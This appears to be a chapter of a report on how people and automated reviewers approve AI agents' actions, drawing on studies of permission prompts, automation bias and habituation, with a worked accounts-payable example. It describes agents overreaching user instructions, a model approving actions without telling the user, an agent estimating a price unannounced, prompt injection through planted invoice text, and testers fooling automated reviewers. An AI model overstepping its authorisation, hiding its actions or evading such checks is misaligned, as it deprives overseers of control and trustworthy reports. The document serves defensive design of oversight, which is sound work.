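Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company hired testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and answered the agent's permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

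Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic's automated reviewer, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that auto mode allowed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

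Requiring approval from both the human and the automated reviewer would have stopped 943 commands. The combined catch rate would have been 0.6 percentage points higher than the automated reviewer's alone and 76 points higher than the human's alone.

The testers also refused only 5% of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer allowed, where a second check would have helped most, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The commands that the reviewer missed were probably hard for people to recognise for the same reasons. This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way if an automated reviewer screened commands first. They might read more carefully because they saw far fewer prompts, or they might relax because a program had already checked.

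Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat.

### How far to trust the figures

A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read a prompt than a paid tester in an artificial project. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests this matters. Studies of experts doing their usual kind of work found either no automation bias or much weaker bias than studies of paid online participants with no stake in the task. But people who know someone is evaluating them may take more care than usual.

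Anthropic also examined sessions from real projects in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

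The fall from 17% to 5% is hard to interpret because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same person over a session. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so the group that reached 50 may have had a larger share of careless testers from the start. Anthropic does not say how many testers were in each group.

The company also had a product to justify, since it published the study when it announced that auto mode would become the default for most individual and team subscribers. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment independently. Willison (2026), in the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, readily accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he wanted more independent confirmation that it protects against prompt injection.

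The automated reviewer's 89% depends on the commands being clearly dangerous. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous requests, found that auto mode missed considerably more than Anthropic had reported. In its own earlier test, Anthropic found that auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent exceeded what the user had authorised. It said then that switching to auto mode was arguably a step back for people who review every action carefully.

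Even if developers on their own projects refused three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half. The study is good evidence that approval prompts of this kind are a weak check, though we can't tell from it how weak they are for a particular company.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Outside the experiment, Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts; it earlier gave the figure as 93%. The company thinks a rate this high suggests many people click by reflex. It may be right, but most prompts are for safe, routine commands that careful users would also approve.

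As the accounts example showed, someone who reads nothing can have almost the same approval rate as a flawless approver. Refusals are also ambiguous. Anthropic does not say how often its testers refused ordinary prompts, so some of the 143 may have refused the dangerous command without recognising the danger.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which shows that they are willing to say no. They refuse only 3% of permission prompts, but this difference doesn't prove that they are careless about permissions. A plan has more in it to disagree with, and a user may reject a safe one because she prefers a different approach.

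Surveys suggest that attention varies by person and by kind of action. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, and 21% said they approve by default. But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete something or to gain extra privileges. Someone who is selective in this way could approve nearly everything and still catch most of the dangerous requests.

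Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%. Many developers who were willing to check an agent's work did not treat a permission prompt as something that needed checking.

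### Following the machine's suggestion

An agent's proposal arrives with the details already filled in, and automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, makes people inclined to accept them. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

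These were specialists doing a familiar task, so a lack of knowledge or interest can't explain the whole effect. But the system was simulated, and they might stop trusting a real product that was wrong this often.

Doctors also miss errors in text written by AI. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors the researchers had planted.

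In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested 36 people supervising a coding agent. Each completed six programming tasks in two rounds. In one task per round, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks did not detect. The instructions warned participants that passing these checks did not guarantee correct code, but in the first round participants found and fixed the mistake in only 10 of 36 cases (28%).

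Participants rarely suspected they had missed something. In 79% of the cases where the mistake remained, the participant rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. So if a company asks its approvers whether they are checking properly, their answers could be sincere but wrong.

Participants who resolved the mistake spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who didn't spent 5.8 minutes. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the code, so the difference doesn't prove that more time would have helped the others find the mistake.

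### Errors that hardly ever come up

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, even if they are looking for it. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025).

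Kunar and colleagues describe two changes that may explain why people miss rare targets. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they say one is there. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes another explanation, that people's minds wander more often when there is seldom anything to find.

The effect also appears when people label images to train AI models, which can inherit the labellers' mistakes. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the pictures showed cancerous cells, the students missed, on average, 51% of those pictures.

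Combining seven students' answers by majority vote slightly raised the miss rate. A vote cancels out individual errors only if most people are right, and here most people were wrong about the rare cases. A company that adds a second approver should therefore let either approver block a payment, since two people who see the same long run of good payments may miss the same bad one.

Only 1% of the accounts agent's proposals are bad, which matches the frequency of targets in Wolfe's hardest condition. Checking a payment is different from searching a picture, so the finance employee won't necessarily miss 30% of the bad proposals. But the effect suggests she would miss some even if she looked at every proposal, which the earlier calculation didn't account for. It also means her job gets harder as the agent improves. If the agent made only one bad proposal a day, she would have less reason to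 expect one and might miss a larger share.

### Prompts that all look the same

Habituation is when people respond less to something because they keep seeing it. Unlike the prevalence effect, which depends on how many prompts are bad, it depends on how often people see similar prompts. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 seconds within three exposures.

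Changing how a warning looks can slow people's habituation to it. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) describes research using brain scans, eye tracking and a field study, which reported that people heeded warnings 20 percent more of the time when the appearance varied slightly. Software companies usually give every prompt the same box and buttons, so a request to delete a database can look much like a request to list some files.

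People who have learned to ignore harmless notifications can carry the habit over to security warnings that resemble them, as Vance, Eargle and colleagues describe in *The Fog of Warnings*. The finance employee might approve a payment too quickly because she has spent the morning dismissing calendar reminders.

A third of the developers surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. The true share is probably higher, because people don't always notice when their attention slips.

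Habituation could explain why Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session. But testers late in a session had also gone longer without seeing a dangerous command, so the prevalence effect could produce the same decline. Researchers could separate the two by varying the number of prompts and the share of dangerous ones independently. The difference matters because redesigning the prompts might reduce habituation but would not change how rarely dangerous commands appear.

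### Hurry and pressure from other people

Time pressure gives an approver more reason to accept an AI's proposal. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports on 28 medical experts who assessed tissue samples with AI advice. The researchers measured how far the experts moved towards the AI's answer, on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it completely. The average rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it.

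That is a modest increase, and relying more on advice does no harm if the advice is good. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), which appears to describe the same experiment, found no significant effect of time pressure on accuracy. The AI's advice did more visible harm, leading experts to abandon a correct judgment 38 times and to fix a wrong one 29 times. However, the experts still had some time to look at each sample, which an approver with four seconds might not have.

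People also save effort where they can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI system's suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when correcting them took extra work. Each pause for approval also reduces the benefit of using an agent. A developer told Salerno and colleagues that approving each request defeats the purpose, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

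The evidence on social pressure is thinner. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) found in an online experiment that people imitate others' use of AI partly because they expect to regret standing out. This suggests that an approver whose colleagues accept everything may hesitate to refuse. But *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) points out that people's concern about how others see them could make them use AI advice more or less. Neither experiment involved approving an agent's actions, so while they show that social pressure could matter at a checkpoint, they don't show how much.

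### What effort and training can change

Of these causes, automation bias responds best to effort and skill. Taken together, the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) suggest that financial rewards for accuracy make people more willing to override AI advice, and more accurate as a result. But the advice still made them much less willing to say they didn't know, whatever the stakes. That is a problem at a checkpoint, where an approver who isn't sure should hold the payment.

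The form of the reward matters too. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an experiment with 180 participants, found that fixed incentives led some people to chase the reward at the expense of good decisions, while adaptive incentives reduced overreliance on AI. If a finance department paid staff a bonus for every payment they refused, they would probably refuse more payments, but not necessarily the right ones.

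Knowledge of the work helps more than familiarity with AI. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, which included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, the beginners resolved 17% of the hidden mistakes and the advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This is a reason to teach the finance employee how invoice fraud works before teaching her to use the agent. She would also need to keep practising. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who leave a task to an automated system gradually lose the skill they need to check it.

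Feedback may also help. After Dissanayake's participants saw how their first three solutions had performed, they resolved 51% of the hidden mistakes in the second round, up from 28%. There was no comparison group without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. One alarming incident may not keep an approver careful for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. These numbers are small, so the evidence is only suggestive.

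Telling people about the risks looks less promising. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Knowing about the problems probably didn't make developers careless. Heavy users may hear about more problems, but the difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents.

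Trying harder helps less when errors are rare. In one experiment by Kunar and colleagues, students looked for cancers in mammograms, and the researchers falsely told some of them that they were missing far more than most people. These students then missed fewer cancers, but they also reported more that weren't there. They had become more willing to report a cancer without getting better at telling which images showed one. Similarly, if a manager criticises the finance employee for missing a fraud, the employee may refuse more good payments as well as more bad ones. Emphasising the medical importance of the task also reduced misses, but asking people to sign a pledge to do their best did not.

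*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prevalence effect also persists when people are made to wait before they answer or are shown which parts of an image they haven't looked at. In the paper's own experiments, mixing in extra images known to contain a target did help, especially when the planted targets matched the real ones. This suggests that planting duplicate invoices would help the employee spot duplicates but do little to help her notice a changed bank account.

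Planting targets changes the approver's task, and reducing habituation and time pressure also requires changing it. An approver can't choose to find the five-hundredth identical prompt as striking as the first, and training can't fit a six-minute check into 48 seconds. The company has to send her fewer prompts, make the risky ones look different, or reduce her workload. Standing rules can cut the number of prompts, but they don't necessarily reduce harm. In an experiment that Salerno and colleagues cite, rules that users wrote themselves stopped fewer unauthorised actions than case-by-case approval did.

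Anthropic still advises users to personally review the agent's high-stakes changes to live systems. Its testers had poor results, but they had to spot one dangerous command in a stream of routine prompts, with no reason to expect it. The advice is consistent with those results if the reviewer knows the system and sees only a few such changes a week.

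## Choosing which actions a person must approve

To shorten the finance employee's queue, the company has to decide which of the agent's 600 daily proposals she needs to see. The program that executes the agent's tool calls can carry out a proposal, refuse it, pass it to an automated reviewer, or hold it for her. The choice should depend mainly on how much harm the action would do if it were wrong.

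### Sorting actions by consequence

Whether a person must approve an action depends mostly on whether anyone can undo it, how large the loss could be, whether it affects people outside the company, and whether it involves sensitive data such as bank details. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) treats reversibility as the most important criterion, because it "converts an error into a cost". If the agent files an invoice in the wrong folder, somebody loses a few minutes moving it. Another criterion in the paper is whether an attacker can influence what the agent reads, which applies to the accounts agent because anyone can send it an invoice.

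Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes and suggest a default rule for each.

| Class | Meaning | Default rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Changes nothing outside the agent | Run it |
| Restorable | The agent can put everything back, and no outsider has seen the change | Run it, then notify someone |
| Compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
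| Hard to recover | Undoing it takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Nobody can recall it or make up for it, as when private data leaks | Never without a person's authorisation |

An undo button doesn't always make an action reversible. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's edit but also erased whatever a colleague had written since. But a company can sometimes make an action easier to undo by delaying when it takes effect. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* counts a trade as partially reversible while the trader can still cancel it. If the accounts agent's payments don't leave the bank until evening, an employee who spots a mistake at noon can still stop the payment.

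An agent can use one tool for actions in several classes. The accounts agent uses the same payment tool to send $40 to the office cleaners and $50,000 to an unfamiliar account, so the rules have to depend on the details of each request. The table uses invented amounts to show how the company might sort these requests.

| Proposed action | Reason | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Changes nothing | Allow |
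| Pay up to $5,000 to a supplier's long-standing account | Limited loss, and the supplier will probably return an overpayment | Automated reviewer |
| Pay more than $5,000, or pay a new supplier | Large or unfamiliar risk | Person |
| Change a supplier's bank account number | Every later payment depends on it | Person |
| Send suppliers' bank details outside the company | Nobody can undo a disclosure | Forbid |
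| Raise the agent's own spending limit | Weakens the other rules | Forbid |

If a law or contract requires a particular person to authorise a payment, it has to go to that person whatever its class.

People will disagree about some of the classes. When Sufi checked 148 of the project's draft ratings with help from an AI system, only 75 of the new ratings matched the drafts, and most of the others were stricter. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a language model played three reviewers who judged the same 125 actions. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Before a company can write its rules, it therefore has to decide how much risk to accept.

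### How current products sort actions

The coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic now rely on similar layers. OpenAI's Codex runs most commands in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. If an action would go outside the sandbox, a separate model can decide whether to allow it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with figures from OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative to four of those, so only three reached the user, who would otherwise have faced 720 prompts.

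OpenAI combines all three kinds of standing rule for network access. According to *Running Codex safely*, the company allows the destinations it expects Codex to need, blocks those it doesn't want Codex to reach, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

Claude Code allows reading and most edits within a project, and in auto mode it sends nearly everything else to an automated reviewer. The reviewer has more than twenty default rules against actions such as mass deletion, turning off logs and skipping a required code review. It is designed never to approve sending secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

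Auto mode also sets aside some rules that users wrote themselves. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had created a rule letting some commands run without an approval prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything.

General-purpose assistants are less consistent. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five products from the two companies in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that needed a permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which controlled a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. Under the Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting, a model sometimes approved actions without telling the user. Michael and Roesner conclude that users often have to choose between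 constant prompts and an automated reviewer they can't inspect or control. Automated review is becoming more common, since Anthropic announced in October that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans.

Meta's system for approving code changes also uses past results. According to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026), a set of instructions for Meta's coding agent qualifies for automatic approval only if its changes have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people have rarely rejected or reversed them. Each set also has a daily limit. Changes that went through the system caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other changes. The system selects low-risk changes, however, so this doesn't show that automated review is fifty times safer.

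### The case for and against automated reviewers

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, one stopped dangerous commands far more often than people did. It also has a narrower job than the agent. Trębacz and colleagues point out that an agent built to finish tasks has a reason to treat an approval step as an obstacle. In OpenAI's tests on invented cases of overeager behaviour, an automated reviewer refused 90.3% of the actions it should have refused.

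The other 9.7% got through, and an attacker can search for similar cases. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands and that the reviewer should not be treated as a guarantee of security. The reviewer also does not cover what an agent does inside the sandbox.

Developers also have to choose how much to show the reviewer. Anthropic shows its reviewer the user's messages and the agent's actions but withholds the agent's explanations and the documents it has read, so the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision and instructions hidden in a document can't reach the reviewer. However, the reviewer also can't tell whether the agent looked up a detail or made it up. OpenAI typically also shows its reviewer the agent's messages and relevant tool results.

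A model that reviews the accounts agent's payments can't notice that one is going to the wrong supplier if it never sees the invoice, but if it reads the invoice, it may obey a sentence a fraudster put there. An ordinary program that compares the account number with the one in the signed contract avoids both problems. The company should use such programs for every check it can state exactly, and keep the model for judgments it can't reduce to a comparison.

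Another possibility is to train the reviewer on the user's past decisions. Wu, Yang and colleagues built a model that predicted with 85.1% accuracy whether a person would let an agent share a piece of data (*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*). But they also found that people often grant too much or too little access. A model that predicts people's choices well will repeat those mistakes. A reviewer trained on people who approve 97% of prompts would learn to approve almost everything.

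### When people write their own rules

Standing rules reduce the number of prompts only if the people who write them are willing to settle questions in advance. Yan (2026) tested this willingness in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, all from the United States and none working in software, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions around a trip. The task required 11 of these, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, actions beyond what the user had asked for, and included buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet and reading private messages.

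Some participants approved or refused every action. Others decided only on the ten actions a model had picked, which included all seven cases of overreach. The rest began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

| | Approving every action | Automated review | Own rules |
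|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, in seconds | 142 | 120 | 129 |

People who set their own approval rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed every action, after Yan adjusted for the different actions and their order. The rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them.

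The participants decided little in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were prompted about 199 cases of overreach, and they approved 133 of them. Only 15 cases ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Even for private information, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". Choosing "never" would have blocked all the overreach and nothing useful, though they had no way of knowing that when they set the rule.

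Why they then approved so much is less clear. People who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, so the remaining prompts went to people who were more open to those actions. This may explain some of the difference, but not all of it, because the 39.6% includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Yan also added people to the rules group without random assignment, though the gap was similar, at 25 points, among participants recruited earlier.

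Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision until the agent is waiting for an answer. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to a recipient the user has approved several times and asking about new ones. Likewise, the finance director could more comfortably allow the electricity company's usual monthly bill, paid to its usual account, than "spending" in general. Rules can also forbid too much, as when the participants' "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the task required.

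### Why Yan's participants refused so much more

In Yan's study, people who had to review every action refused 59.6% of the overreaching ones, more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands (13.6%). They also approved 94% of the actions the task required, so they weren't refusing at random.

Yan's participants knew that deciding was their job, because Yan had told them to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant". Anthropic's testers had signed up for a coding study, and the permission prompts interrupted their work. Yan's participants also saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and more than a third of those prompts described overreach. Anthropic's testers each had a single dangerous command to spot.

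The warm-up questions probably helped as well. Before the task, Yan asked participants whether an assistant should, without being told to, buy a pass or optional add-on, post publicly about them, delete an old record, look through their finances or read their private messages. Those questions covered six of the seven cases of overreach, and participants who had to approve every action refused 68% of those six. Only 4 of 34 people (12%) refused the seventh, a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. That rate is close to the result for Anthropic's testers, but the call was also the least harmful of the seven.

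The two studies also measured different things. Someone might refuse a $12 insurance policy because they don't want it, without noticing that the assistant has exceeded its instructions, while recognising a dangerous command takes technical knowledge. The studies differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much each difference contributed, but a company could copy several of the conditions in Yan's study. It could make checking payments a separate task, show the employee examples of bad payments beforehand, and send her fewer good ones.

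### A filter for the accounts agent

Suppose the company's rules and automated reviewer together send the finance employee 60 of the 600 daily proposals, including five of the six bad ones. Bad proposals then make up 8.3% of what she sees instead of 1%. At six minutes each, reviewing the 60 takes her six hours.

Suppose that without the filter she would catch 13.6% of the six bad proposals each day, or about 0.8. That rate comes from Anthropic's testers, who were looking at computer commands, so it may be wrong for payments. With the filter she can stop at most five, so she does better overall if she catches more than about 16% of those five. If she would have caught 40% without the filter, she needs to catch more than 48% with it. In general, a filter that finds five of every six bad proposals is worth having if her catch rate with it is more than 1.2 times her rate without it.

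Showing people fewer prompts should help, because they do much worse when errors are rare and prompts are many. Yan's results are a reason for some caution. In that experiment, the model sent people only ten of the 18 actions, seven of them overreach, and they still refused a slightly smaller share of the overreach than people who saw all 18. But 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone, and overreach wasn't rare in either group, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of cutting prompts from 600 to 60.

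It may also be optimistic to assume that the filter finds five of the six bad payments. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of code changes and catches 60% of those that would cause an incident. A filter that good would send the employee an average of 3.6 of the six bad payments. She would have to catch about 23% of those to beat the unfiltered arrangement, and even if she caught them all, 40% of the bad payments would go through.

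In the original example, one bad payment a day goes through without the employee seeing it, or about 21 a month. The loss depends on which payment it is. If it is the $50,000 fraud from the earlier example and the other five are the $200 duplicates, an employee who catches every bad payment they see saves only $1,000 of the $51,000 at risk. Large payments and changes to bank accounts should therefore always go to the employee, even when the automated reviewer classifies them as safe.

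### What the approver never sees

With this filter, the employee has no part in 540 of the 600 decisions, so the company should not record those payments as approved by a person. A standing rule can be a real human decision about a kind of payment if someone with authority, such as the finance director, adopts it and answers for the results. That person should also be ready to withdraw it. At Meta, for example, instructions that start causing incidents lose their automatic approval.

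The filter's mistakes are harder to deal with because the employee never sees them. She could catch all five bad payments that reach her each day without knowing that the filter had let a sixth through. The usual remedy is to check a random sample of what the filter let through. If the company added ten of the 540 unreviewed payments to her queue each day, she would see the missed one only about once every 54 working days, so the sample would prevent few losses. But it would reveal a filter that had stopped working. If 5% of the unreviewed payments were wrong, a week's sample of 50 would have a 92% chance of containing at least one bad payment.

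A delay gives people another chance to intervene. Meta's system waits for a set time before it applies an automatically approved change, during which a person can reject it. This helps only if somebody checks the change during the delay, so it can't replace approval for the most serious actions.

### Harmless steps that add up

Rules that judge each action separately can miss a harmful sequence. The accounts agent could send $50,000 to one supplier in eleven payments, each below the $5,000 limit. It could also read a supplier's contract and then quote the prices from it in a routine email to one of that supplier's competitors.

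Some filters look at more than one step. Anthropic's reviewer treats a chain of commands as a single action, and if the agent writes a program and then runs it, the reviewer evaluates what the program does. Once an agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi classify any action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied this rule to recordings of 29 test runs in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. The rule would have paused that action in all 29 runs, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that required approval only for actions that change something. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, it added nine prompts to the simpler rule's 1,895. It caught the 11 extra cases only because it counts visiting a web page as a possible way to leak data, so the advantage may not extend to other kinds of attack.

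A running total can catch sequences of actions that nobody has thought to describe. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military AI agents. Each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible), and the agent must stop for fresh authorisation when the total reaches a limit. The accounts agent could have a simpler budget in dollars, such as $5,000 a month to any one supplier without review. The employee would then have to review the second of the eleven payments. A fraudster who knew the limit could stay below it, but would then get at most $5,000 a month through that supplier.

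Approving a plan lets the employee see the whole sequence of actions before it starts. Eleven payments to one supplier on the same day look strange in a list, even if each looks normal alone. People also seem readier to object to plans than to single requests, judging by the rejection rates in Claude Code. Because agents can depart from their plans, the software should compare each later action with the approved list and hold anything that isn't on it. It should also hold any change to a bank account, even one in the plan, until the employee has checked the new number.

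## What the approver is shown and has to do

With the filter in place, the finance employee reviews about 60 proposals a day and has six minutes for each. How well she uses those minutes depends partly on what the screen shows her. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) found in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* that people approved 55% of unsafe actions with a conventional prompt and 24% with a redesigned one.

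The study's 80 volunteers reviewed an agent's actions in email, cloud documents and purchasing. Each made 12 decisions, and half the actions broke a restriction the user had set at the start. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and only the file's history reveals the problem.

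Each group of 20 volunteers used a different screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 |
| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 |

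Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step only reorganised the facts, and its benefit is less certain. After adjustment, it cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point cut to a 3.8-point rise. It made no difference to violations that depended on several linked steps, where both groups approved 7 of 30.

The volunteers also knew that reviewing was their job, and half the actions they saw were bad, so the finance employee would probably do worse. But reviewing a proposal took only 17 seconds longer on the best screen than on the worst, or 17 minutes over 60 proposals.

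### Commands instead of effects

Many real prompts show no more information than the first two screens in that experiment. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of agents misusing files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, including the 80 with automatic approval and 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files (some reports involved both). People who can't make sense of prompts have little reason to keep answering them instead of turning on automatic approval.

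In one example, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a line of code that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched the file for both words. It also included an option to stop asking about the editing command, which would have let Codex edit other files the same way without asking. The user needed to see only the file's name, the old word and the new one.

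We can't tell from these reports how often prompts fail, because few people post online about a prompt that stopped a deletion. Better prompts would have fixed only part of the problem. The same analysis lists the model's own mistakes as a cause in 168 reports and the software around the agent in 218, with many reports counted more than once.

In their October 2026 study, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey on what people look for in approval requests. About a third of respondents skim requests, 32% check which file the request names, and 25% focus on the command or title. Most are more willing to approve a request that has clear limits (81%) and less willing to approve one that would delete files (69%) or doesn't fit the task (67%). One interviewee had approved an action and then watched the agent do something they hadn't expected.

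These answers describe what people believe they do, and they may be less careful in practice. But the answers suggest that a prompt should make an action's scope and purpose obvious. Salerno and colleagues also recommend that the prompt show whether and how the action can be reversed.

### What a request should contain

A bad request to change a supplier's bank account might look like this:

> Allow `update_supplier(id=2291, bank_account="...9052")`?
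> Reason: supplier confirmed by email.
> **Approve** · **Always allow** · Refuse

The finance employee can't tell from this request which supplier is involved, what the old account was or who sent the email. A good request for the same change would contain seven things, illustrated here with invented details.

| Part | What the employee sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | All payments to Northfield Printing will go to a different bank account, starting with $50,000 on Friday | Accounting system |
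| What changes | Old account ends in 4417, in use since 2019; new account ends in 9052 | Accounting system |
| Undoing it | Finance can restore the old number, but may not recover money already sent | Fixed text for this kind of change |
| Who asked | An email on Tuesday, from an address Northfield has not used before; no employee asked for it | Mail server |
| Evidence | The email and the signed contract, side by side; the contract gives the account ending in 4417 | Original documents |
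| What is uncertain | Nobody has called Northfield to confirm; the agent found no letter from the bank | Call log and agent |
| Alternatives | Keep the old account, or hold Friday's payment and call the number in the contract | Fixed text for this kind of change |

If the change were genuine, the same request might show an email from Northfield's usual address and a logged call to its accounts department. For an outgoing message, the effect is mostly the text. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, reports that nearly all of them disliked a task in which the agent sent an email without showing it to them first. The students who wanted no interruptions while the agent searched files still wanted to confirm before it sent an email.

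The row on uncertainty matters, though designers may be tempted to leave it out because it makes the agent look less capable. In a study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company asked an agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. In a second study, participants judged finished answers with the help of different summaries. They caught 65% of the wrong answers when the summary listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but only 39% when it was a flowchart of the agent's steps. The tasks differed between summaries, which may explain some of the gap. One participant ranked the list first because it showed what the agent couldn't find.

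The alternatives should be other things the employee could do, not just the agent's second guess. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points, which could be chance, on questions it had answered incorrectly. A second account number from the same fraudulent email would help the employee even less.

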